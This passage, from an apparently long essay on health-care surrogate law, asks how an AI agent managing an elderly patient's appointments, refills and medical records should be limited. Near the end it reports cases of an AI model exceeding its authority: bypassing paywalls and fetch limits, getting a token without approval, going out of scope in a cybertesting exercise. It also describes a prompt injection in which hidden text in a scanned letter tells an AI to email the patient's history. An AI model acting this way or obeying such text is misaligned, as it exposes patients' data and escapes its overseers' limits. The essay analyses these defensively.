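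Some patients take much longer to recover. *Persistent Delirium in the Elderly* (2026) describes a woman whose clinicians assessed her capacity repeatedly over many medical encounters. She sometimes refused important treatment while documented as lacking the capacity to refuse it. A long loss of capacity can be reversible. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* (2020) cites British research in which 83 percent of psychiatric inpatients labeled incapable at admission could make treatment decisions again after a month of treatment. A pause that expired automatically after four days would suit neither kind of patient, so its length should depend on new examinations.

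### Help that leaves the decision with the patient

Between Monday and Friday there may be hours when Ana is slow but can follow an explanation. Supported decision-making is meant for people in this position. Under the Act, someone can help a person understand, make or communicate a decision. Inés might go through the options with her mother, but Ana would decide. According to *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* (2026), nearly 40 US states recognize the practice in legislation. Some of the help is simple. *Admission to intensive care* (2026) recommends dealing with hearing or sight problems, relieving pain and promoting sleep so that critically ill patients have a chance to decide for themselves.

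An AI aid can help in the same way, within limits. The Act allows "technological assistance" for communicating a decision, but understanding is a separate requirement. If software turns Ana's few halting words into a clear sentence, she has communicated. Repeated explanations may also bring her to understand the decision, and under the Act it does not matter how she came to understand it, as long as she understands it herself.

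This matters most during the capacity examination. A physician who took away Ana's communication aid might find her incapable only because she could no longer make herself understood. Yet an AI aid trained on two years of her messages could produce a sensible answer in her style while she was too confused to follow the question. The physician would need to see what Ana herself typed or said, and could ask her to explain the choice again without wording suggested by the AI.

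Kerr and Gruben's *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (2019) makes the most direct comparison between AI and surrogates, although it is mainly about doctors. Kerr and Gruben observe that health care is moving from substitute to supported decision-making for patients, while AI that diagnoses and recommends treatment is beginning to substitute for doctors' judgment. They fear what the psychologist Stanley Milgram called an "agentic shift", in which people hand responsibility for an outcome to another authority and merely carry out its decisions. They give the example of a driver who obeys the navigation system even when the car is clearly heading the wrong way. They conclude that developers should keep diagnostic AI as a support for doctors.

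The argument applies fairly easily to patients, since Kerr and Gruben based it partly on research on patients. They cite evidence that people who cannot make their own decisions may become passive and feel incompetent, and a small Australian study in which people with brain injuries or intellectual disabilities gained confidence from supported decision-making. They also defend the "dignity of risk", meaning a person's freedom to make choices that others think unwise. None of this shows that an AI agent would make Ana passive, and the navigation example is an anecdote. She may be very glad to stop booking her own appointments. The concern is stronger for treatment, because someone used to approving whatever the software proposes might approve an operation in the same way.

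Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else "in all aspects of life". The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. The committee that oversees the convention reads Article 12 as requiring support in place of substitute decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with any law that transfers a person's decisions to someone else when their capacity falls below a threshold. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) discusses the criticism that such laws offer support only "up to a point". Defenders of a threshold can reply that no amount of help would have enabled Ana to decide on Monday night, and someone had to. They can still accept that the threshold should not cut off help too early.

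*Mind, machine, and the law* (2026) applies Article 12 to assistive neurotechnology and argues that people must also keep the right to decide whether to use such a device. By the same reasoning, Ana should be free to refuse an AI aid, and her refusal should not count as evidence that she lacks capacity.

The main objection to supported decision-making is that support can become steering. *Care and choice architecture* (Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with relatives of adults with intellectual disabilities, concludes that careful support can work as "choice architecture", which means arranging options in a way that influences what people choose. The paper does not treat this as necessarily wrong, but says it requires care and attention to what the person wants. Inés steers her mother a little whenever she decides which option to mention first. An AI aid does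 the same, and if it favors one option, it may steer thousands of patients toward it.

Removing the aid would not solve this, because doctors and leaflets also frame choices. A better safeguard is to ask Ana again with the options in a different order, preferably with a different person asking. If her answer changes with the order, she needs more time or a clearer explanation before anyone treats it as her decision.

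## Which acts can be delegated, which need express words and which cannot be

After a physician has found that Ana lacks capacity, Inés's general appointment is enough under the Uniform Law Commission's Act for her to make decisions about most treatment, including an operation or a new drug. For a few other acts, she needs express authorization, meaning specific words from Ana in a written or electronic record.

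Voluntary admission to a mental health facility is one of these acts. Even with Ana's authorization, Inés can agree to a stay only up to a maximum. This is either the number of days Ana specified or the number for which state law lets a guardian commit someone without the involuntary commitment procedure, whichever is less. (The drafters' comment has "greater" instead of "less", which looks like a slip.)

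A long stay in a nursing home can also need express words. The Act's text bars Inés from agreeing to a placement of more than 100 days in any of three cases: Ana objects, another living arrangement is reasonably feasible, or Ana is not terminally ill. If Ana had specifically authorized long placements, Inés could agree to one even over Ana's objection. The comment describes a weaker rule that applies only when the patient objects, so a court may have to choose between the text and the comment. States can change the 100-day limit, which the drafters based partly on the longest nursing-home stay that Medicare covers.

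The Act also protects people with long-term disabilities who routinely use a ventilator, or artificial nutrition or hydration, and have not objected to it. The drafters note that such treatment can be routine health care for these patients. A health-care agent or default surrogate may agree to withdraw it only if the patient expressly authorized this, if the treatment is not necessary for the patient's life or well-being, or if the patient's health has declined sharply with no prospect of recovery and the patient has not shown, in words or otherwise, a wish to continue.

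Some acts need a court's approval. A default surrogate cannot make a decision that state law forbids guardians to make, or lets them make only with a court's specific approval. The drafters give the example of sterilization. If a state requires court approval before a guardian can consent to it, a patient's brother cannot avoid the court by acting as default surrogate. This limit does not apply to a health-care agent like Inés, whom the patient chose. A guardian needs an express court order to revoke a patient's advance directive.

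### England's longer scale

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* grades powers more finely. Someone who helps a confused patient wash and eat needs no appointment if they take reasonable steps to check the patient's capacity and reasonably believe that the patient lacks it and that the help is in the patient's best interests. The holder of a lasting power of attorney over welfare can accept or refuse ordinary treatment, but can do the same for life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly says so. A court-appointed deputy can never refuse life-sustaining treatment or order a doctor to hand the patient's care to a different doctor.

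Under the Act, nobody can make certain decisions for another person, such as consenting to marriage, sexual relations or a child's adoption, or voting in an election. The official note *Excluded decisions* explains that if a birth parent's consent to adoption is missing, no attorney or deputy can supply it, and nor can the Court of Protection. Adoption law has its own rules for proceeding without that consent.

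Powers over money follow a similar pattern. Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) lists acts that a person holding a financial power of attorney may perform only if the document expressly says so. They include making gifts, creating or revoking a living trust, changing a beneficiary and delegating the authority to someone else. A general grant of power to do everything the principal could do does not cover them. The list follows a national model, whose drafters worried about the risk to the principal's property and estate plan.

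### What makes an act need a more specific grant

Most of these rules fit the rough principle that the graver, less reversible or more personal an act is, the more specific the grant of authority must be. Nobody may vote on another person's behalf because voting is so personal, even though it is neither dangerous nor permanent.

But the gravity of a decision does not explain the American list well. If Ana had pneumonia, Inés could refuse a ventilator under her general authority, even though Ana might die. Yet she would need express words to place her mother in a nursing home for four months. An English attorney would need express words to refuse the ventilator. The American drafters seem to have also considered where patients need protection from the people deciding for them. The drafters say in their comment that the limit on default surrogates is meant to stop families from getting around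 the protections for disabled people in guardianship law. They give no such reason for the nursing-home rule, but a family worn out by caring for a parent has its own reasons to prefer a placement. The same concern applies to an AI agent whenever its operator earns money from one choice and not from another.

Who granted the power also matters. Inés can do some things that a default surrogate cannot, and an English attorney can do some things that a deputy cannot, because the patient appointed them. By analogy, a permission that Ana selected should reach further than one the operator switched on for her. OpenAI's default allows whatever actions the company counts as low risk, and a patient who never opened the menu has not expressly authorized any of them.

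English law also makes some instructions easier to withdraw than to give. A patient can refuse most future treatment orally and in everyday words. To refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, the patient must sign a document before a witness, stating that the refusal applies even if life is at risk. Yet the patient can withdraw that refusal orally while they still have capacity. An AI agent's settings could likewise require the patient to take deliberate steps to widen its permissions, but let them narrow those permissions just by saying so.

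### Whether a capable patient can delegate consent

Ana can decide for herself for now, but she may find treatment decisions exhausting and want someone else to make them. The comment to the American Act recognizes that she can tell a doctor to do whatever Inés thinks best in a particular situation. English law gives an attorney no authority over treatment while the patient has capacity, though the patient can presumably still choose to follow her daughter's view.

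The comment permits only a narrow kind of deferral. When Ana defers, she already faces a decision, speaks to the clinician herself, and gives an instruction that covers one situation, so she does not give Inés a standing power to consent for her.

Informed consent stops clinicians from treating people without their permission, and it lets patients weigh the risks according to what matters to them. Ana gives permission when she defers to Inés, but whether she has also weighed the risks depends on how much she knows at the time. If she says "Whichever Inés prefers" after the cardiologist has explained what living with a defibrillator involves and what may happen without one, she has accepted either of two outcomes that she understands. But if she says in January that Inés may agree to whatever comes up that year, she has accepted outcomes that nobody has described to her.

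However, a right to decide arguably includes a right to let somebody else decide, and patients sign consent forms unread every day. Clinicians generally let patients decline details such as the complication rate, and Ana may sleep better without knowing it. But a patient who declines such details still knows that she is going to have an operation and can call it off that morning, whereas under a standing delegation she might not learn that there was anything to decide.

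Ana could defer to her AI agent instead. The comment covers only a health-care agent, who must be an individual, but a capable patient may reach a decision in any way she likes, and the choice is still hers. If the AI agent recommends the defibrillator and Ana tells the cardiologist yes, she has consented, provided the cardiologist has explained what she is agreeing to. But if the AI agent sent the yes through the portal because of a setting she had chosen months before, the cardiologist would have no sign that Ana understood the operation or even knew about it.

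A capable patient who defers to someone else may also have less legal protection than one who cannot decide. The Act imposes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, on a health-care agent who exercises or purports to exercise the powers it grants. The power to make treatment decisions for Ana does not begin while she has capacity, so the Act may impose no duty on the person she defers to, although other law might.

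### Limits that the patient cannot lift

Ana could not authorize her AI agent to do everything, even in express words. US states allow only licensed people to practice medicine, which generally includes diagnosing and prescribing, and patients cannot waive that requirement. The agent may ask for a refill, but a prescriber normally has to authorize it.

Medical-device law restricts the operator. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it advises health professionals rather than patients. An operator that advertised its AI agent as able to adjust Ana's heart drugs might first have to meet the agency's requirements. This may be one reason OpenAI says its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment.

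Clinicians are a further check. Under the Uniform Law Commission's Act, they may refuse a request for care contrary to generally accepted standards, whether it comes from the patient or a surrogate. They must then explain the refusal and try to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide the care. An AI agent should not be able to get an unsuitable drug by asking for it repeatedly.

### The grading applied to Ana's AI agent

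The table below applies these principles to Ana's AI agent while she has capacity. It is a proposal, not existing law, since no statute sets these levels. A "standing permission" is one that Ana grants in advance. "Confirmation" means the AI agent asks her about the particular act and waits for her answer.

| Act | Authority the AI agent should need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Move a check-up from Tuesday to Friday | Standing permission, with a limit on repeated moves | Ana can easily move it back |
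| Ask the insurer whether it covers a scan | Standing permission | The question commits her to nothing |
| Request a refill of an unchanged prescription | Standing permission that names the drug and has an end date | A pharmacist still checks the request, but her doctor may have changed the dose |
| Book a visit that costs money | Standing permission up to a spending cap; confirmation above it | She can absorb a small mistake |
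| Cancel a cardiology visit | Confirmation | The next opening may be months away |
| Send her whole record to a new clinic | Confirmation that names the clinic | Ana cannot undo a disclosure |
| Appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug | Confirmation after Ana has read the appeal | The appeal makes factual claims in her name |
| Change her cardiologist | None beyond suggesting names; Ana chooses | This is a health-care decision under the Act, and the operator may earn a fee from it |
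| Join a clinical trial | None beyond finding information; Ana consents in person | The trial may benefit future patients more than it benefits her |
| Stop a heart drug or change its dose | None; Ana decides with her prescriber | A mistake could harm her within days |
| Agree to a long nursing-home stay | None; Ana decides, or Inés within the Act's limits if Ana lacks capacity | Ana could lose her home and much of her freedom |
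| Decline a defibrillator | None; Ana decides, or Inés if Ana lacks capacity | Ana could die, and the choice depends on how she wants to live |

The AI agent can move a check-up only a limited number of times because small delays add up. If it postpones the same visit whenever something clashes, Ana could go half a year without seeing a doctor, even though no single change mattered much. The Act's 100-day threshold for nursing homes reflects a similar idea. Inés can agree to a few weeks of rehabilitation under her general authority, but the Act treats a stay beyond the threshold as a different kind of decision.

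Booking and cancelling are in different rows because an unwanted appointment wastes an hour or a fee, while a wrongly cancelled one could leave worsening heart failure undetected. English law similarly lets a deputy accept life-sustaining treatment but not refuse it.

Some of these placements are debatable. Each confirmation takes a little of Ana's attention, and if she gets ten a day she will probably start approving them unread, which is a reason to leave easy errands to standing permissions. She could also loosen some of the rules herself, for example by letting the AI agent cancel visits to the podiatrist but not to the cardiologist. Changing cardiologists is a harder case. Choosing a new one takes a patient a minute, and she may live with the result for years, so there is still reason to ask her even if she has just moved to a new city, knows no doctors there and might be happy with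 any well-reviewed one nearby, though asking her to pick from three unfamiliar names may then add little.

### How software can enforce the limits

The usual way to block a forbidden act in advance is with an access token, a digital credential that lets software use specified parts of an account for a limited time without the password. Ana's portal could issue a token that lets the AI agent view openings and move visits but not cancel them. The portal would then reject any request from the AI agent to cancel a visit, whatever the reason.

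Confirmation steps work if the language model cannot skip them. The portal, or a separate part of the operator's system, should hold the request until Ana answers. She also needs to see what she is approving, so "Cancel cardiology on March 3; next opening June 9" is more useful than "Allow this action?" Spending caps are simpler, because the payment service can decline anything above the limit. But a cap limits only spending, so it would not block a decision to stop a drug or decline a device, which costs nothing.

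Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that ordinary tokens suit AI agents poorly because a token's contents are fixed when a server issues it, but an AI agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They would instead limit which resources an AI agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and would check its authority again at each request.

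Their system stores permissions as a graph of relations between users, AI agents and resources. A request succeeds only if the requester currently has the required relation to the resource and meets any conditions on that relation, such as an expiry time. In Ana's case, one relation could connect her AI agent to the refill list for a single drug until June 30. A request on July 1 would fail without anyone having to cancel the permission.

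AI agents also call on other AI agents. Ana's might ask a delivery company's AI agent to bring her tablets. Ibrahim and Li want authority to narrow at each such step, which they call attenuation. Under this rule, Ana can give her AI agent only powers that she has in her accounts, and it can pass on only powers that she has given it. The delivery company needs only an address and a time, so its AI agent should not get access to Ana's lab results.

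Surrogate law is stricter about delegation. An English lasting power of attorney cannot let the attorney appoint a substitute, and Utah requires express words before a financial agent can delegate. For errands, attenuation is probably enough, because the rule against delegation covers only discretion. But if the delivery company's AI agent proposes something that needs Ana's confirmation, the question should go to Ana, and her own AI agent should not be able to answer it for her.

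Messages are harder to control than bookings. With seemingly clerical permission to write to the cardiologist, an AI agent can decline the defibrillator, stop a drug or dismiss the doctor in a single message. A token that simply allows messages would allow all of these. The operator could add a filter for treatment decisions, but it would miss some. It would be safer for the agent to draft messages and for Ana to send them, except for fixed forms, such as a request for a different time, which the agent could send itself.

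### Whether AI agents stay within their limits

An operator can also instruct the AI agent not to do certain things, but this is the weakest kind of limit. Ibrahim and Li discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an AI agent reads, and conclude that instructions alone cannot reliably prevent it once the agent has powerful tools. A web page about heart failure could contain such a command, and Ana would have no reason to suspect it.

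AI agents can also overstep without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

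Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, reports that Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of election data from the state of Georgia, though access to the data normally costs a fee. It obtained public vote totals without human authorization but did not access or change any voter registration records. Anthropic has since added safeguards against similar actions. The harm was slight, but the case shows that an agent can get a token without having authority. If a clinic's system gives tokens to any software that requests one, having a token is not evidence of what Ana agreed to.

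Similar failures could easily occur in Ana's errands. The sensitive form could be an insurance appeal she has not read, and the restricted data could be a specialist's notes she has not agreed to share. Anthropic's cases show that a current model sometimes does such things, but they cannot show how often it would do them in a thousand bookings.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Because this was a hacking exercise with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off, the rate is no guide to how an AI agent would handle refills. It is more relevant here that the testers had deliberately left internet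 access on, which gave the model a way out of the simulation it was supposed to stay inside.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic later removed that way out by cutting web access in all of its internal tests. The operator of Ana's AI agent cannot go that far, because the agent needs a connection to book anything. But the operator could restrict the agent to her portal, her pharmacy and her insurer, and each of them could check every request against what she has allowed. The agent might still send the right pharmacy a request for the wrong drug, but the pharmacy's system could reject it if Ana's permission named the right one.

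## What access to medical records an AI agent should get

Inés can have one power, access to Ana's medical records, while her mother is still well. By default this power, like her others, begins only when Ana is found to lack capacity. But section 18(c) of the Uniform Law Commission's Act lets Ana write in her power of attorney that Inés may see, copy and share the records from the day of the appointment. The drafters give this option because Inés may need the records to work out whether she should start acting, and because many capable patients want help with decisions they will still make themselves. Inés can help more with those decisions if she knows the facts.

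The first reason applies poorly to an AI agent, because the agent should not decide whether Ana has lost capacity. The second reason applies well because, if Ana asks about a high potassium result, software that can see her record can tell her what has changed and whether a medication might be the cause, as Lutes and Hughes suggest.

When Inés reads the records, however, she has a fiduciary duty to Ana, even while Ana makes every decision herself. The Act imposes no such duty on an AI agent's operator. The operator may also keep a copy of what its software reads, while Inés will soon forget most of the chart. And even Ana's daughter gets early access only if Ana authorizes it in writing. The drafters' reasoning therefore supports giving an AI agent the records that help Ana understand her care, but it is a weak argument for giving it everything.

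The drafters probably did not foresee that early access could let Inés connect Ana's records to an AI agent while Ana is well and unaware of it. Inés could do this because she may consent to disclosure of the records as well as read them. Her duty of loyalty should stop her from doing it against Ana's wishes, but it would be simpler for Ana to state in the document whether Inés may do it.

### Legal routes to the record

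The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds most health-care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Under HIPAA, someone outside the hospital can get Ana's record in four main ways.

| Route | What Ana does | Must the hospital comply? | Can an AI agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own right of access | Asks for a copy, or approves a connection to her portal | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, as a tool that Ana uses to exercise her right |
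| Direction to a third party | Signs a request that names the recipient and where to send the copy | Yes, within 30 days | Its operator can be the recipient |
| Authorization | Signs a longer form that covers what, to whom, why and until when | No | Its operator can be the recipient |
| Personal representative | Appoints someone who gains legal authority over her health care | Yes, as if Ana had asked | No, because software cannot hold that authority |

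*Why depend on the individual’s right of access to facilitate the disclosure*, from the US health department (HHS), compares the middle two routes and warns that a 2020 court order in *Ciox Health v. Azar* overrides parts of HHS's guidance. The court limited patients' directions to electronic copies of electronic health records and lifted the cap on fees for copies sent to third parties.

Operators have reason to prefer a route that obliges the hospital to comply. *Patient-directed record requests put privacy at risk*, in Becker's Hospital Review, criticized third parties for discouraging patients from signing authorizations and having them sign directions instead. Patients who signed directions missed the notices that an authorization must contain. An authorization has to describe the information specifically, state a purpose and an expiry date or event, and explain the right to revoke.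 These are good things to tell someone about to connect her records to software, and an operator could put them all on its consent screen even though it relies on Ana's own right of access.

Software cannot be a patient's personal representative, but the rule that a representative's access extends only as far as their authority is worth copying. HHS gives the example of someone whose power of attorney covers only life support. The hospital should treat that person as the patient only for information relevant to that decision, and should not accept their signature on a release for marketing. A doctor who reasonably suspects a representative of abusing the patient may also refuse to deal with that representative. An AI agent's access should likewise be limited by its authority, so an agent that only books visits should see only what it needs to book them.

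Sometimes the AI agent doesn't need access to the record. If Ana changes cardiologists, the AI agent can ask her old clinic to send her file directly to the new one. The clinic may do this without any form from her, and HHS thinks it should. The record remains covered by HIPAA throughout.

### What protection the record loses outside the hospital

When Ana connects her medical record to a consumer AI agent she chose herself, HIPAA no longer protects the copy the operator receives. According to HHS, the hospital is not liable for what the operator does with that copy, and generally cannot refuse to send it on the grounds that the app shares data for research or stores data unencrypted.

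HIPAA still applies if the app handles the data on the hospital's behalf, so it can cover some of a company's handling of patient data but not all of it. Broderick (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* that OpenAI would let health-care organizations connect ChatGPT to records. HIPAA could protect Ana's potassium result when her hospital opens it in ChatGPT but not when she opens it there herself.

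Other rules apply to the consumer copy. The insurer AvMed says most third-party apps are regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deception, such as sharing personal data after promising not to. Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, also cites the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires many health apps to tell users about leaks and unauthorized disclosures, and FTC orders against BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral. The FTC had accused them of passing users' health information to advertising platforms.

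Ana's protection may depend on where she lives, because state laws vary. Utah restricts what mental-health chatbots may do with users' data. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further by requiring companies to get consent to collect or share consumer health data beyond what the requested service requires, and by letting people sue over violations.

### OpenAI's promises and its critics

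OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on connected medical records, or on conversations that use them, and not to target ads with them. This holds whatever training setting the user has chosen for other chats. OpenAI's policy paper *Keeping Patients First* (2026) argues that patients should be able to direct AI tools to their records, and that firms outside HIPAA should offer strong encryption, real user control and openness about training. The paper calls on policymakers to strengthen patients' access rights, but it addresses its recommendations on privacy outside HIPAA to companies and proposes no new law in that area.

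Critics doubt that a promise is enough. In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked how OpenAI would handle police requests, especially for reproductive health data. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*, a press item republished by EPIC, adds that a litigant may find it easier to subpoena the data from OpenAI than from a hospital. It also claims that no federal rule like HIPAA's would stop OpenAI from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. That is right about HIPAA but understates the FTC's power, because selling the data while promising not to would be deceptive.

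The product's history gives Geoghegan's worry some support. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* promised to isolate health conversations to keep them "protected and compartmentalized", and Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported that health information would stay separate from other chats. Crawford said at the time that this separation had to be airtight because OpenAI was exploring advertising. By late July, the separation, which had been the main privacy feature in January, was optional, and users could let ChatGPT draw on their records in any conversation. OpenAI had a reasonable explanation: more than 70 percent of early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space. It also asked users for permission and repeated its January promise not to train its foundation models on connected records.

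Information can also spread through memory. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from connected records, but it can create them from conversations about health. If Ana discusses her heart failure with ChatGPT, the diagnosis could come up later when she uses it to plan a holiday.

### How an access token differs from a password

Federal rules have led providers to adopt interfaces through which patients' apps can fetch records, and Healthcare Innovation's *ONC Report* dates the rollout to 2023. The usual connection works like this:

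1. Ana asks the AI agent to connect to her hospital, and it opens the hospital's own sign-in page.
2. She enters her password there, where the operator cannot see it.
3. The portal shows her which kinds of data the app wants, such as lab results and medications, and she approves or declines.
4. The hospital's server issues an access token that covers those kinds of data for a limited time.
5. The AI agent presents the token with each request, and the server refuses anything the token does not cover.

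If Ana gives the AI agent her password instead, it can do whatever she can do in the portal, including reading every note, writing to her cardiologist and cancelling visits. The password works until she changes it, and the hospital's log shows only that Ana signed in. Flexpa's *The Future of Healthcare is Patient to Agent // Part 2* (2026) argues that a portal login proves who the patient is, but not that she gave an AI agent permission for a particular task. The argument is sound, though Flexpa has an interest in making it because it sells connections to health records.

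### What family carers do with portal passwords

Many hospitals already offer proxy accounts, which are a safe way to let another person into a patient's portal. With a proxy account, Inés would have her own login to Ana's record. Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* that this arrangement gives patients more control over granting and withdrawing access, and lets clinicians see who is writing to them.

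Few families register a carer for portal access. *Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. In all six that measured registration for adult patients, fewer than 3 percent of portal accounts had a registered carer. But carers also used the portals through patients' own logins. Four studies of adults examined who wrote the messages sent from those logins. In two, which covered people with diabetes and people aged 85 or over, carers wrote between 20 and 60 percent of the messages. The other two found smaller shares.

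The gap between how often carers send messages and how often they use their own login is clearer in dementia. Wec, Nothelle and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Portal Messaging in the Context of Dementia*, read 100 message threads from the year after a diagnosis and found that carers had sent 89 of them. Yet Gleason (2023), in *Care Partners of Persons with Dementia Use of Shared Access*, found that only 10.4 percent of older patients with dementia at one health system had someone who used a proxy login, compared with 3.3 percent of those without dementia. The samples differ, but together they suggest that many relatives write through the patient's own login.

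Hospital staff sometimes recommend sharing the password. Physician's Weekly reported a study by Latulipe and colleagues in which personnel gave this advice at 19 of 25 hospitals without proxy accounts and 23 of the 69 with them. Salmi, Peereboom and colleagues (*Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved*, 2024) partly blame sign-up procedures so burdensome that families work around them.

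Telling people about proxy accounts may not be enough to get carers registered. Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025), in *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals*, spent a year promoting the accounts with brochures, posters and reminders at clinics in three US health systems. The study covered 16,005 patients aged 65 or over, and 10.3 percent of them had a registered carer. Among patients without one, 0.7 percent gained a registered carer in the six months before the campaign and 0.6 percent in the six months after it. Of 91 carers who answered a survey, 48 usually signed in as the patient, 31 usually signed in as themselves, and the rest did both. The study had no comparison group, and only 15 percent of those invited answered the survey, so the split among carers is a rough guide.

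The site with the most registered carers had a stricter policy. When someone other than the patient wrote under the patient's login, staff warned in reply that they might deactivate the account. The policy may have led more carers to register, though the site was a geriatric clinic, where more patients need a carer.

These studies suggest that patients will give AI agents their passwords wherever the official route is slow or does not do what they want. This may be less of a problem for reading records, because connecting by token takes only a few steps. It is likelier to be a problem for actions such as requesting refills. If Ana's portal issues no token for refill requests, a general AI agent with a browser can sign in as her. A clinician would then take its messages for Ana's own. On the Monday when delirium set in, a series of clear, polite messages in her name could make a doctor think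 she was lucid.

Password sharing should be easier to stop with AI agents than with relatives, because an operator can stop its software from entering portal passwords for all its users in one update, whereas a year of posters could not change the habits of thousands of families. The operator has little incentive to do so if hospitals offer no better way to connect. After interviewing ten older patients, Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* that portals ask who has just signed in and steer carers towards a proxy account. They accepted that the question might seem to condone password sharing. A portal could do the same with an AI agent that identifies itself, and immediately offer Ana a token connection.

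### How much of the record to share

Flexpa thinks an AI agent needs the whole medical record, because one lab result means little without the patient's drugs, allergies and history. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, is doubtful. He notes in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* that a doctor who refers a patient with a breast mass to a surgeon sends the imaging, pathology and relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years ago. This selection protects the patient's privacy and shows the surgeon what to focus on.

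How much of the medical record an AI agent needs depends on the task. If a patient asks whether she can take a new painkiller, an agent that can't see her kidney results could give advice that harms her. To book an eye test, it needs almost nothing from her chart. The agent could start with access to her drugs, allergies and recent tests, and ask for more when a question requires it, though this would mean a few extra prompts.

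Until recently, patients had some privacy because their records were scattered. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that 59 percent of people in the United States had more than one portal or online record in 2024, but only 7 percent used an app to combine them. An AI agent that collects everything saves Ana a lot of work, but it also combines her psychiatrist's and podiatrist's notes in a file that no single clinic had held.

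Tokens usually grant access by type of data, which makes it hard to keep sensitive material out. An AI agent with permission to read diagnoses of heart failure can usually read diagnoses of depression too. The regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026) excludes psychotherapy notes from the right of access, but the term covers only a therapist's separate notes on sessions. Diagnoses and prescriptions for mental illness are in the ordinary record. Before the first transfer, a portal could list the sensitive categories it has found and let Ana leave some out. If she does, the agent should be told that the record is incomplete, or it might tell her that a drug is safe without knowing that she takes another drug that interacts with it.

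Medical records can be misleading. Cohen describes an emergency note that calls a Black patient drug-seeking, though the patient has sickle cell disease, which causes agonizing pain. An experienced clinician may recognize the bias, but an AI agent might repeat the label in a summary for the next clinic. Records can also be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medication list may still include a drug the patient has stopped taking, so Ana's AI agent should check with her before requesting refills from that list.

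Ana's record also contains facts about people who never agreed to share them. Her family history might include Inés's breast cancer, and a genetic test on Ana can reveal a risk that her daughter shares. OpenAI invites users to add family history when they set up Health, and this can be medically useful. Ana needs nobody's permission to mention it to her own doctor, but a consumer company is a different kind of recipient. Federal law bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic information, which includes family history, but the ban doesn't cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. The Record describes the alarm among customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe when their data went up for sale in its bankruptcy. An AI agent should leave out relatives' details unless they are needed to answer the question, and should not pass on their names when "a close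 relative" would do.

### Instructions hidden in the record

Reading a record can also expose an AI agent to prompt injection, because documents, like web pages, can contain hidden commands. A language model receives Ana's request and the text of her documents as one stream, and it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction from her. A scanned referral letter might contain a line in tiny print telling any AI system to email the patient's full history to a certain address. A chart is harder to tamper with than a web page because hospital staff write most of it, but charts also include outside letters and files that patients upload.

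A read-only token stops the AI agent from altering the hospital's files, but it would not prevent the theft, which would go through Ana's email, where the token has no control. The danger arises when the same software can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages. A general personal agent connected to Health can do all three.

OpenAI says that before ChatGPT does anything in another connected app that could disclose health information, safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. OpenAI also tests these safeguards with simulated attacks, but it gives no failure rate. Ana would be better protected if the AI agent could send health information only to recipients she had already named, and a separate program enforced the list. A hidden instruction could still distort a summary of her record, so each important statement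 would need a link to its source document.

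## The standards surrogates must decide by, and how often they miss them

Once Inés has authority to decide about the defibrillator and has seen her mother's records, she still needs a rule for choosing. Section 17 of the Uniform Law Commission's Act gives health-care agents and default surrogates two standards to apply in a fixed order.

Inés must first use substituted judgment, which means making the decision Ana would have made. She has to follow any direction in Ana's advance directive, and Ana's other goals, preferences and wishes as far as she knows them or can reasonably learn them. If she has none of this information, she uses the best-interests standard and chooses what she believes is best for Ana. She must then give the most weight to what Ana is expressing at the time, in words or otherwise, and also consider Ana's values and the risks and benefits of the treatment.

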